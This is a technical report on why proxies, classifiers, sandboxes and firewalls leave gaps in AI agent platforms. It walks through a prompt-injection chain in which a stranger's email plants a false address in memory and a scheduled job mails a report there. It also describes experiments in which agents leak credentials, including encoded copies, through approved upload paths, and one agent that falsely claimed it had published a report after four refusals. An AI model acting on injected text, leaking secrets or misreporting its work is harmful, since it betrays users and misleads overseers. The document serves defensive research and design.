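# Security gaps in AI agent platforms that proxies, filters and sandboxes cannot close

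## How an agent platform works and where outside protections attach

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, editing files, running commands or sending messages. The model takes in text and produces text. The surrounding program, the agent platform, does everything else. Other writers call it the harness or the orchestration layer. It assembles the text that goes to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, stores what the agent should remember, loads add-ons and starts tasks on a schedule.

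Many people and companies run agents on platforms they did not write. They protect these platforms from the outside with relays that inspect traffic, filters for suspicious text, containers that confine the program, and rules about which network addresses it may reach. Much of the appeal of these protections is that operators can add them without changing the platform's code. How much each one covers depends on where it attaches, and therefore on the platform's internal layout.

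### The parts of a platform

An agent works in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides the loop into planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the stored state. The model acts through tool calls. It writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, the platform runs the tool, and the result goes into the model's next input. Some tools come with the platform. Others belong to outside services, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools in that format is called an MCP server. It may be a tiny local script or, in an example from *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a full cloud service such as GitHub.

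Much of the public evidence on platform security, including published advisories, concerns OpenClaw. This is a personal assistant that people run on their own machine or a rented server and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A single always-on process, the Gateway, holds the chat connections, configuration and credentials. OpenClaw's defaults, as described in *The trust boundary*, suit a single trusted operator. Sandboxing is off, and shell commands run on the host machine without an approval prompt.

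A model retains nothing between calls, so the platform has to store information for it. OpenClaw does this in plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, USER.md holds the user's preferences, and dated daily notes hold the working detail. The platform loads the first two files at the start of a session. Agents can also search saved sessions, which are transcripts of earlier conversations. By default, an OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway process, including other users' transcripts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* classes this as intended behaviour, because the developers treat each Gateway process as one zone of trust and expect people who distrust each other to run separate processes.

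Add-ons are either skills or plugins. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the platform loads into the model's input. A plugin is code that runs inside the platform's own process with the platform's rights. A relay outside the platform can read a skill's instructions, because they must pass through the model's input, but a plugin can open a credential or alter a file without producing a prompt or a tool call. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises operators to treat both skill folders and plugins as trusted code. OpenClaw does not itself block dangerous plugin code at installation, but operators can configure their own command to check for it.

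An agent can also start sub-agents, which are additional model sessions that take over part of a task. The scheduler can start work without anyone messaging the agent. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs remain after the chat that created them ends. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, when a job runs in its own fresh session, no one is present to clarify or approve.

That last point weakens approval prompts, the requests for a person's consent before a risky action. When a command in a scheduled OpenClaw run needs approval, the run waits for an answer, but choosing "Always allow" creates a standing permission, so later runs proceed without a prompt. Logs help investigators only if they contain the right facts. OpenClaw's trust record for a memory file, for example, lists only the latest tracked write, which may not be the one that made the file untrustworthy.

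### Prompt injection and the division of control

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. It works because the model receives everything as one long text. *Agentic AI and Security* describes how the platform fetches an issue or an email and adds it to the document the model is completing. The platform may add a remark that the passage is for information only, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

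Better models follow such text less often. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers counted a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, may well have been higher. The same page cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them. If an agent reads incoming mail all day, an attacker can also try again with each email they send.

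So the layers around the model have to help protect it, and different people control those layers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes the model, the system controls, the harness and the tools. Model developers train the model to give some instructions priority over others. Deployers can set up much of the system controls, including sandboxes, access rights, monitoring, and checks on inputs and outputs. Harness providers write the harness. Suppliers control the tools themselves, but deployers and users choose which ones to connect and with what permissions. An operator who installs someone else's platform therefore has considerable control over system controls and tool access, but very little over the model or the harness.

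The brief describes the harness as a natural control point because agent actions pass through it, and warns that corrupted memory can steer an agent long after the original source is gone. It lists detectors for suspicious text, ways of marking outside text so the model can recognise it, and blocks on unfamiliar links, but none of these harness controls records who wrote a stored memory. The brief also groups the harness with the model as a source of probabilistic failures. That fits how the model reacts to text, but the harness is ordinary code, and its file writes and task starts can follow fixed rules as strictly as a firewall does.

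### Five outside protections

A model proxy relays messages between the platform and the model provider. It reads the whole input, including instructions, memory files, conversation and tool results, and the model's reply, including any tool calls. It can refuse an input, cut passages out, or drop a reply before the platform acts on it. The proxy receives only finished text, so it gets no information about a passage's origin if the platform stores that in a database instead of marking it in the text.

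A tool gateway relays calls between the platform and its tools (OpenClaw's Gateway process is something else). The gateway reads the tool's name, the arguments passed to it and the result. It can refuse a call, restrict an argument such as the recipient of a message, or withhold a result from the model. MCP makes a tool gateway fairly easy to insert because the calls share a format. The gateway cannot intercept built-in tools that write a memory file or create a scheduled job within the platform's own process, because those calls never leave the process.

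Content classifiers are models trained to recognise attacks. Operators usually run them within a proxy or gateway, on whatever text passes through. They can flag or block text, but they miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions classifiers that read a model's internal activations, which are an option only for whoever runs the model. Text that does not resemble an attack is harder to catch. A false statement about a changed delivery address looks like ordinary correspondence, and training on attack phrases cannot teach a classifier the true address. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* gives a similar reason for controlling writes to memory: scanning content cannot reliably catch poisoned facts.

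A sandbox confines a program at the operating-system level by limiting its files, processes and network connections. Its protection depends on what the operator puts inside it. OpenClaw can run its whole Gateway process in a container, or leave that process on the host and run only the tools in containers, which by default have no network and a read-only root file system. An operator can put most platforms entirely inside a container, but OpenClaw can isolate only the tools because its developers built a point where the platform hands over tool runs. Putting the whole platform in one container leaves its memory files, credentials and plugins together inside. If only the tools run in containers, the sandbox cannot restrict the platform's own writes.

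Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar gap. Its sandbox isolates shell commands, but the agent's own Read, Edit and Write tools access the host's file system directly with the user's rights, as Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains. Only the platform's permission rules restrict those tools.

Network rules are the simplest of the five. A firewall checks the destination of a connection and blocks addresses that are not on its list, but it does not normally inspect the data being sent. *Agentic AI and Security* describes two ways data can leak through web access: a request for an image can carry stolen data in its address, and a comment on an issue tracker may be visible to the public. An allow-list blocks the image request if the attacker's server is not on it, but it does not block the comment if the agent needs the issue tracker for its work.

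### Outside the model and outside the platform

Writers on agent security often recommend controls "outside the model", meaning controls that code enforces, as opposed to instructions in the prompt. The advice is sound, but these controls can still be part of the platform, and readers easily take the advice to mean controls outside it. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic describes memory files as context that the model takes into account but that cannot enforce anything. It directs users who must block an action to a hook, a piece of code that runs before a tool call and blocks the action whatever the model decides. The hook can do this only because Claude Code's developers built a place for it to run. OpenClaw's scheduler is also code outside the model, and OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* locates it inside the Gateway process.

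The Frontier Model Forum recommends fixed controls outside the agent's "reasoning loop", which could mean either a firewall or a permission check in the platform's code. An operator can install a firewall right away, but the permission check has to come from the platform's developers. If they already offer it as a setting, the operator only has to switch it on. Otherwise, it is a platform change, a control that requires altering the platform's code or design.

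### From an email to an action

The following example assumes a platform that keeps its memory in a file and records nothing about who wrote each line.

1. A stranger sends the user an email. Among other things it states that weekly reports now go to a new address.
2. The mail service notifies the platform, which starts an agent session to summarise the message.
3. The platform builds the model's input from its standing instructions, the memory file and the email.
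4. The model returns a summary and a request to save a note about the new address.
5. The platform adds the note to the memory file.
6. The session ends, and the platform stores the transcript, with no link from the note back to the email.
7. The next morning the scheduler starts a job that the user created a month ago: prepare the weekly report and send it.
8. The platform builds a fresh input from the job's instructions and the memory file, including the note.
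9. The model reads the note as the user's own arrangement and requests a message to the new address.
10. The platform passes the request to the mail tool, which sends the report.

| Step | Outside protection that sees it | What that protection does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email arrives | None; the mail provider's own filter acts earlier | – |
| 2. Session starts | Network rule; tool gateway if the platform fetches mail through an outside tool | Whether the sender has any authority over the agent |
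| 3. Input goes to the model | Model proxy, classifier | Which passages the user wrote, unless the platform marks them in the text |
| 4. Model asks to save a note | Model proxy, classifier | Which sentence in the input led to the request, and whether the user would agree |
| 5. Platform writes the note | Sandbox around the whole platform, as a permitted file write | That the content came from a stranger |
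| 6. Transcript goes into storage | The same sandbox, as another permitted write | That the note and the email belong together |
| 7. Scheduled job starts | None | – |
| 8. Note enters a new input | Model proxy, classifier | Who wrote the note |
| 9. Model requests the message | Model proxy, classifier | Whether the user chose the address |
| 10. Report leaves | Tool gateway; network rule | The gateway reads the recipient but not the reason for it; the network rule has only the mail service's address, which is on the list |

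The proxy can most easily link the note to the email at steps 3 and 4, when it has both the email and the request to save the note. By step 8 the email is no longer in the input, and the note looks like any other line of the file. A proxy could archive past emails and compare each new input with them, which would catch copied sentences, but models tend to write notes in their own words. The forget command described in OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* has the same limit, since it removes exact quotations from a chosen session but leaves untracked paraphrases in place.

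Blunter measures work at the two ends of the chain. A tool gateway that allows mail only to approved recipients stops step 10 regardless of what the memory file contains, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests such a limit. However, the agent then cannot write to anyone new until somebody edits the list. The limit also covers only one action, and the same false note could still distort a calendar entry or a report that goes to the right person.

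OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends a separate mail-reading agent with a fresh sandbox for each message and no file, shell, web or scheduling tools, so that agent cannot perform step 5. This depends on per-agent tool rules that OpenClaw's developers wrote into the platform. It also leaves open how to pass the agent's summary safely to the main agent. The summary may include the stranger's claim, and OpenClaw lets agents message one another unless the operator turns this off.

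OpenClaw's own memory code stores the provenance of each indexed memory (where it came from) in database columns that the model cannot alter by writing text. The possible origins are the owner, the agent, an untrusted source and the system. The code also keeps one trust record each for MEMORY.md and USER.md. If the agent writes to either file in a turn the owner did not start, or after a tool has returned content declared as coming from the network, the platform marks the file untrusted and stops loading it automatically. In the example, the write at step 5 would mark the file untrusted and step 8 would leave it out, without anyone having to judge the note's wording.

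Under this protection, a single untrusted write stops the user's genuine notes from loading automatically, along with the stranger's, and later tracked writes do not restore them. The rule about network content also depends on each tool declaring its results. If the user asks the agent to read a stranger's attachment saved on the local disk, the notes that follow count as the agent's own. The treatment of daily notes is less clear. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* says that they stay out of the start of a session, but OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that today's and yesterday's notes load automatically after a plain reset command. OpenClaw's developers caution that checks on origin do not prevent every poisoning attack.

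Even so, the mark on the file relies on a fact that none of the five outside protections had at step 8. A checkpoint is a place where a control can inspect an event and allow or block it, but it cannot use information that never reaches it. A part of the platform is uncovered attack surface if an attacker can influence it and no checkpoint has both the event and the information needed to evaluate that event. In this example, the uncovered surface includes at least the writing of the note, its storage and its return the next morning. Operators and the developers they depend on need to know which of these steps can be secured only by changing the platform.

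## What theory says a checkpoint can enforce

Computer scientists worked out most of what a checkpoint can and cannot do long before anyone built AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and write their own programs on them. Its existing defences kept outsiders off the machine but could not stop a user with a legitimate account from writing a program that took control of the operating system and read other people's files. An agent that reads mail has a similar problem, because the stranger's text is already inside the system when the attack begins.

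### Checking every request

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel advising the Air Force, proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The system must invoke the monitor every time, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without such analysis, nobody can know whether the monitor works or whether it can be bypassed. Developers of agent defences still measure their work against these three requirements.

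Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke its monitor. The supervisor did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely and testers had already broken into it several times. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson adds that a service in most such systems could not find out which program was calling it, and so could not judge whether the request was proper. The built-in tools of an agent platform are in much the same position, because they run with the platform's rights regardless of whose text prompted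 the call.

Anderson thought that adding security to a finished system was unlikely to work. He made an exception for a system that only answered database queries, which could be secure on existing hardware if every query passed through the monitor, users could do nothing except send queries, and the builders were trustworthy. The reasoning behind OpenClaw's separate mail-reading agent is similar.

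In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the demand for constant checking into the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and caution about remembering earlier approvals, because authority can change. OpenClaw's "Always allow" is such a remembered approval.

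Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse by default and list what they permit. If someone makes a mistake in a list of approved recipients, a legitimate message usually fails and its sender complains. A mistake in a list of forbidden phrases, or by a content classifier, can let an attack through without anyone noticing.

### Whose authority, and whose knowledge

A monitor that checks every request can still approve one it should refuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the administrators gave it the right to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had the right to write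 there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the administrators who installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file could not supply one for it.

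An agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses the user's account to send mail to a recipient specified in a stranger's email. The mail service checks the account and finds it genuine. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks for programming languages and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions.

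Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) discuss where designers should put a check in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argue that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the applications at the ends of a connection. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network verifies every packet, a disk may misread the file before it is sent, or a program may corrupt it after it arrives. The receiving application therefore has to read the copy back from its disk and compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), which is then compared with the original's.

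"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT, where programmers trusted a network to deliver data intact because it checked the data on each hop between gateways. One gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data within its own memory, where no check applied, and over time this corrupted source files of an operating system. That fault was accidental, but a false note in an agent's memory can spread in a similar way. A proxy may allow the incoming email, a sandbox the file write, and a gateway the outgoing message, but the damage happens between those checks, when the platform stores a stranger's claim as if it were the user's.

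### Rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor could enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a violation. Firewalls and reference monitors both work this way. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected from a finite record of the run. "Never send mail to an address off this list" is a safety property, but "The user eventually receives the report" is not, because the report might still come however long the user has waited.

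Secrecy is harder to enforce than limits on access. Whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happens. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, which forbids the program from sending anything after it has read a file. The monitor then only has to record whether a read has occurred. But the rule also blocks every harmless message after a read, and it works only if its author has identified every way the program can send a message, some of which may be deep in the code.

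*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) reaches a compatible result for AI systems. A monitor that observes every action and can block any of them can exactly enforce any policy that names a set of harmful actions. Under the paper's assumptions, whether a perfect guardrail for judging text exists depends on the policy, not on the quality of the engineering. This favours checking what an agent does over checking what it reads, if someone can list the harmful actions in advance. Sending a report to an address the user did not choose is hard to list, because the same message to the same address may be harmful or harmless depending on whether the user chose the address.

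*Kairos* (2026), a monitor on the agent's host computer, addresses this difficulty by postponing the decision. It can hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply, so the agent keeps working while the monitor gathers more evidence. It can therefore enforce more policies than a monitor that must allow or refuse each request at once. This method suits requests whose real reply the agent does not need immediately, and it helps only if the monitor gets the missing fact in time, for instance from the user's answer to a question.

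### A lower limit on errors

A short calculation gives the price of missing facts. Let x stand for everything a checkpoint has to go on, including what it remembers from earlier events. Let P(x) be the probability of seeing x in a harmless run and Q(x) the probability of seeing it in a harmful one. A rule picks a set B of observations to block. Its false-block rate, the share of harmless runs it stops, is P(B). Its miss rate, the share of harmful runs it lets through, is 1 − Q(B). Together they make

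false-block rate + miss rate = 1 − [Q(B) − P(B)].

If harmless and harmful runs look the same to the checkpoint, P and Q are equal, and the false-block rate and miss rate add up to 100% for every rule. Blocking everything gives a false-block rate of 100%, blocking nothing gives a miss rate of 100%, and any rule in between can lower one rate only by raising the other by the same amount. Randomizing does not help, because a random rule is a mixture of fixed rules that all have the same sum.

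If the two kinds of run look somewhat different, the best possible rule depends on the total variation distance between them. This is the largest gap between P and Q over all possible sets of observations:

TV(P, Q) = max over B of |Q(B) − P(B)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the views are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Since Q(B) − P(B) cannot exceed TV, the two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV. Blocking exactly those observations that are more likely in harmful runs achieves this minimum.

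Suppose a tool gateway can see only what kind of recipient a message has, with these invented frequencies:

| Recipient | Harmless runs | Harmful runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone the user has written to before | 80% | 10% | −70 points |
| New person at a familiar company | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| New person at an unfamiliar company | 5% | 60% | +55 points |

The distance is half the sum of 70%, 15% and 55%, which is 70%, so any rule's two error rates add up to at least 30%. Blocking all new recipients reaches this minimum, since it blocks 20% of harmless runs and misses 10% of harmful ones. Blocking only unfamiliar companies stops less legitimate mail, but its error rates add up to 45%.

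Even the best rule may be unusable if attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful, the rule stops 90 of the 100 harmful runs in every 100,000. It also stops 19,980 harmless runs, or 222 for every attack it prevents. Attackers can also raise the minimum error by taking over the mailbox of someone the user already writes to. Every harmful run then falls in the top row, the distance drops to 20%, and the error rates add up to at least 80%. The rule that reaches this limit blocks all mail to existing contacts, which no operator would accept.

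Suppose the gateway also receives a label stating whether the address came from the user or from outside text. If the label is "outside" in 2% of harmless runs and 96% of harmful ones, blocking whenever it is "outside" stops 2% of harmless runs and misses 4% of harmful ones, which lowers the sum of the two error rates to 6%. Extra information cannot raise the minimum sum, because the gateway can still use a rule that ignores it. If the filter already makes the best use of the information it receives, rewording its instructions or training it longer cannot achieve the same reduction.

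The bound does not rule out filters accurate enough for ordinary use, and neither does *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which gives no positive lower bound on average error. How much harmless and harmful runs differ at a given checkpoint has to be measured. However, the bound is optimistic because it assumes unlimited computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The text of these prompts may still differ from that of harmless ones, but a filter that has to answer quickly cannot use the difference. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that the models people use today are among them.

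### Three kinds of gap

Schneider's monitors work only if their input matches what the program really does, they can stop the program, and the program cannot change them. A checkpoint also needs input that distinguishes harmless runs from harmful ones.

The event may never reach the checkpoint, as when an agent creates a scheduled job with a built-in tool and the tool gateway receives no call. An event that appears only in a log afterwards also counts, because by then it is too late to block it.

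An event may arrive without the information needed to judge it, as the message with the weekly report did at the tool gateway. Shell commands often lack this information too. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, and reports that earlier agent monitors rely on structured calls that explicitly state their targets. A shell command that runs a script may name only the script, not the files the script will delete.

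Finally, the agent may be able to alter the control or its inputs. If the list of approved recipients is in a folder the agent can edit, the agent can add a recipient. If the platform marks the user's words with an ordinary text tag, a stranger can type the same tag in an email. OpenClaw avoids this second problem for indexed memories by recording each one's source in a database.

Anderson's requirements cover missed events and alterable controls, and the small, testable monitor he insists on makes it possible to find such faults. The requirements don't cover missing information. His concept assumed that the system had always reliably identified every user, so the monitor only had to look up what that user was allowed to do. On an agent platform, the user's wishes and a stranger's text can both lead to a tool call through the same model, and the call arrives under the user's name in either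 case.

The gaps also differ in what an operator can do about them. An operator can protect the recipient list by moving it to another machine, without help from the platform's developers. They can sometimes catch a missed event by moving a checkpoint, or by switching off a built-in tool if the platform has a setting for that. But no relay or firewall can supply information that exists only inside the platform or that the platform never recorded.

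### Why operators still want controls outside

A compromised program cannot reliably police itself. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003) makes this point about software that detects break-ins. A detector on the watched machine can observe it in detail, but an intruder who takes over the machine can disable the detector or make it report false data. A detector on the network observes less of the machine but keeps working after the intruder takes over.

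Checks inside an agent platform are exposed in the same way, because a malicious plugin runs in the same process as the checks. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, has this limitation because its boundary is within one Python process and does not isolate arbitrary Python code. *Causality Laundering* (2026) instead puts its monitor in a separate process, as the only relay between the agent and its tools, and claims that this design has all three of Anderson's properties. The claim holds only if there is no other path to the tools, which an operator can arrange more easily for MCP tools than for built-in ones.

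Outside controls also save work. One gateway can protect several platforms, and a security team can review one small program instead of several large ones that change with every release. A platform change protects only that platform's users, and only after its developers agree to make it, whereas an operator can install a firewall today. The firewall will refuse a connection to an unlisted address whether the cause is a prompt injection, a malicious plugin, an ordinary bug or a kind of attack nobody has thought of yet. If an agent emails only twelve colleagues, a list of approved recipients at the gateway may be all the control its mail needs.

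The end-to-end argument allows such controls. Saltzer and colleagues recommend that a network automatically encrypt all traffic if the aim is to stop a misbehaving program from deliberately exposing information. They treat this as a separate requirement from the application's own authentication and protection, and find that neither network encryption nor the application's own measures can fully satisfy both.

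### Information from inside, enforcement from outside

A control is more independent when it sits outside the system it monitors, but it has less information about that system from there. Garfinkel and Rosenblum tried to get both independence and information by placing their detector in a virtual machine monitor, a thin layer of software that runs a whole simulated computer. The detector could read all of that computer's memory, and an intruder inside could not reach it. But it received raw memory and processor state, so it needed knowledge of the operating system's internal structures to turn these into files and processes. An intruder who altered those structures could still mislead it.

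An operator could similarly write a control that reads an agent platform's database and transcripts from outside. Such a control may stop working whenever the developers change the storage format. The information it needs may also be missing, because an agent platform can run without recording who wrote each line of its memory. Garfinkel and Rosenblum largely did not face this problem, since an operating system has to keep track of its processes to run them.

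A platform change can create that record and leave enforcement to a control elsewhere. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the necessary parts. Each protected item in the model's input carries a label giving its source and the uses its owner has authorised. Once the model has filled in a tool call, a monitor compares the contents with the destination and the task's purpose, and forwards only what the policy allows. If a person confirms the call, the approval applies to a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. A tool gateway could make the same comparison if the platform passed it the labels. In the weekly report example, the platform would label the note at step 5 as coming from a stranger's email, keep the label in storage and attach it to the request at step 9. The gateway could then refuse the message at step 10 or ask the user.

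The difficult part is carrying a label through the model, which rewrites whatever it reads. *The Claws in Plain Sight* handles derived values only if someone has registered them in advance. ADEPT, a system more than fifty years old that Saltzer and Schroeder mention, used a cruder method. It gave each new file the highest secrecy level of any data that went into it. Applied to an agent, this method would treat everything the agent wrote after reading a stranger's email as if the stranger had written it. That catches paraphrases, but it also marks much harmless work as suspect, which raises the false-block rate. Information-flow systems for agents try to track influence more precisely.

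The labels also have to be accurate. Agenra's monitor relies on the application to classify sources, describe tools and issue approvals correctly. If someone has compromised the address directory, the monitor can follow its rule exactly and still approve the wrong address. A malicious plugin with control of the platform could attach any label.

An outside control is safer if labels can tighten its limits but never loosen them. Schneider shows that several monitors used together enforce all their rules. Suppose a gateway refuses every recipient who is not on its list, and also every recipient whose address carries an "outside" label. A forged label then defeats only the label rule, and mail still goes only to listed addresses. If a "chosen by the user" label could override the list, the gateway would rely on correct labels from the process it was meant to restrain. Since labels cannot safely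 add recipients, the user must confirm new ones through a channel that bypasses the platform, such as a page that the gateway itself shows.

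## Experiments on outside controls: what they stop and what they miss

If an agent's work includes sending anything, an operator who cuts it off from the network has to reopen some path. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured what gets through that path. Their agent works on a small code repository, and some of its tasks require it to upload a status report to an approved collection service. The attacker can only place text in material the agent reads, such as a README file or a tool's output. The attacker may use that text to ask the agent to upload the repository's credentials file, to the approved service or to another one, or to change a protected build file.

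### Five configurations

The researchers ran every task under five configurations. With no controls, the agent could use the network and write to any file in the repository. The guard configuration checked each tool call against fixed rules before it ran, and allowed uploads only to the approved service. The sandbox configuration removed network access and made the protected files read-only. The combined configuration used both, with a mediator outside the sandbox to carry out the uploads the guard approved. The last configuration added a payload check, which refused any upload containing a complete line from the credentials file.

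Each run used a fresh dummy secret and two local servers, one standing in for the approved service and the other for an unapproved one. A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either server, if the unapproved server received anything at all, or if the agent added or changed a protected file. The researchers determined this from the delivered bytes and saved files rather than the controls' own logs, which can record a block even when the data leaves by another route.

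The first set of 110 runs used seven attack tasks and four harmless ones, and the second set of 300 runs used 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. Every task ran twice in each configuration.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmless tasks completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, second set | Harmless tasks completed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
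| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a payload check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented every attack from causing harm, but it also blocked every upload the user wanted. Those uploads were its only failures on harmless tasks. Adding the mediator allowed uploads again, but it also let stolen secrets out. In the second set, the guard alone had missed four disclosures and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox stopped the file changes, but the mediator delivered the secret in all four disclosure runs.

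These are small experiments. The agent ran on one local model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and no attacker adapted to the defences. Some attacks failed even without controls, so a zero in the table does not always mean that a control worked. The sandbox configurations included a few checks that refused calls before they reached the sandbox. Zero harmful runs out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 8% on these tasks even if all the runs were independent, and repeats of the same task are not. The failures are firmer evidence than the successes, because one delivered secret is enough to show that a rule can fail.

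### Approving a destination is not approving a payload

The guard and the sandbox receive different facts about the same action:

| Action | What the guard receives | What the sandbox receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | The path as the model wrote it | The path after the operating system has resolved it |
| Writing a file | The path as the model wrote it | Whether that location is writable |
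| Sending a web request | The name of the service and the content | The network address |
| Running a shell command | The text of the command | The limits on files and network that apply when it runs |

The guard had the content of each upload, but its rule checked only the name of the service. The problem here was the content being sent, not the recipient as in the earlier weekly report example. A rule that checks only the recipient cannot distinguish a status report from a stolen secret sent to the same service, so its false-block and miss rates must add up to 100%. An operator can fix this particular gap from outside because the request includes the content the rule needs to check.

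The researchers saw the same pattern with two existing products. SafeAgents is a model proxy that scans proposed tool calls and refers some to a judge model, and OpenShell is a sandbox. In a separate set of 80 runs, OpenShell alone prevented harm in all 12 attack runs, but both harmless uploads failed. With SafeAgents alone, the uploads worked, but harm got through in four of the eight attack runs that the researchers could score. With both products and a mediator, the uploads also worked, but in both runs of one attack the mediator delivered the whole credentials file in encoded form. The researchers had built the mediator themselves without a payload check, so they do not report the leak as a flaw in either product.

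### Checking the payload

The payload check in the last configuration blocked both disclosures in the first set. In the second set it missed two, both in the same task, because it matched only complete lines and the agent sent the secret's value without the variable name that precedes it in the file. In a follow-up of 72 runs, the check also missed encoded copies. The researchers' own detector missed three encoded secrets, which they found only by decoding the uploads later. Counting successful attacks by searching for the secret can therefore give too low a number.

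The follow-up also tested a rule close to Schneider's example, which forbids a program from sending anything after it reads a certain file. Once the agent had read the credentials file by name, the control blocked all web requests and shell commands. No secret got out, but the control also blocked all five harmless uploads and all five shell commands that the agent attempted after such a read. In both harmless runs of that task, the agent kept trying until it had used up its ten steps.

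A stricter approach lists the exact content that may leave. The researchers allowed one public status message in four exact spellings. This stopped both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n where the rule expected a line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed it had published the report. A second version accepted different line breaks but still compared the decoded content with the approved message. It allowed both harmless uploads and blocked both attacks, although the researchers designed it after seeing what had gone wrong. An operator can use such a rule for a message with a fixed form, but not when the agent writes a new summary each week.

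Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, reached the same limit with a gateway that had more information. The gateway and the service behind it check who is calling, which resource the call really affects, whether a current permission covers it and whether anyone has already used the approval. In Liu's tests, this design and a single central program that made the same checks both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Where the checks ran made no difference here, because Liu gave both designs the same permissions and labels. But neither can detect a secret that the agent has already read as plain text and then includes in a permitted message.

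Liu's remedy is to keep the text away from the agent. A tool returns a reference to the secret, which the agent can pass to another tool but cannot open. The receiving side then checks the label on the original data. In Liu's tests, this stopped every leak by that route without blocking unrelated work. It suits files that the agent only has to forward. It gives no protection if the agent must read the file to do its job or can get the text some other way.

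### Limiting reach and damage

Outside controls work best when they limit what any action can access, regardless of why the agent attempts it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system with and without a sandbox, keeping everything else the same. In the benchmark's 313 cases, which include disguised commands and attempts to reuse old approvals, the agent itself is the attacker. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time without the sandbox and 7.7% with it. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

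Jing calculated the 7.7% with a model of how the sandbox would behave in each case. Running 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox gave nearly the same overall rate, 7.6%, but the two methods gave different results for many individual cases. The size of the improvement is therefore more reliable than any list of which attacks the sandbox stops. For comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval before any dangerous operation. Overall, they still allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

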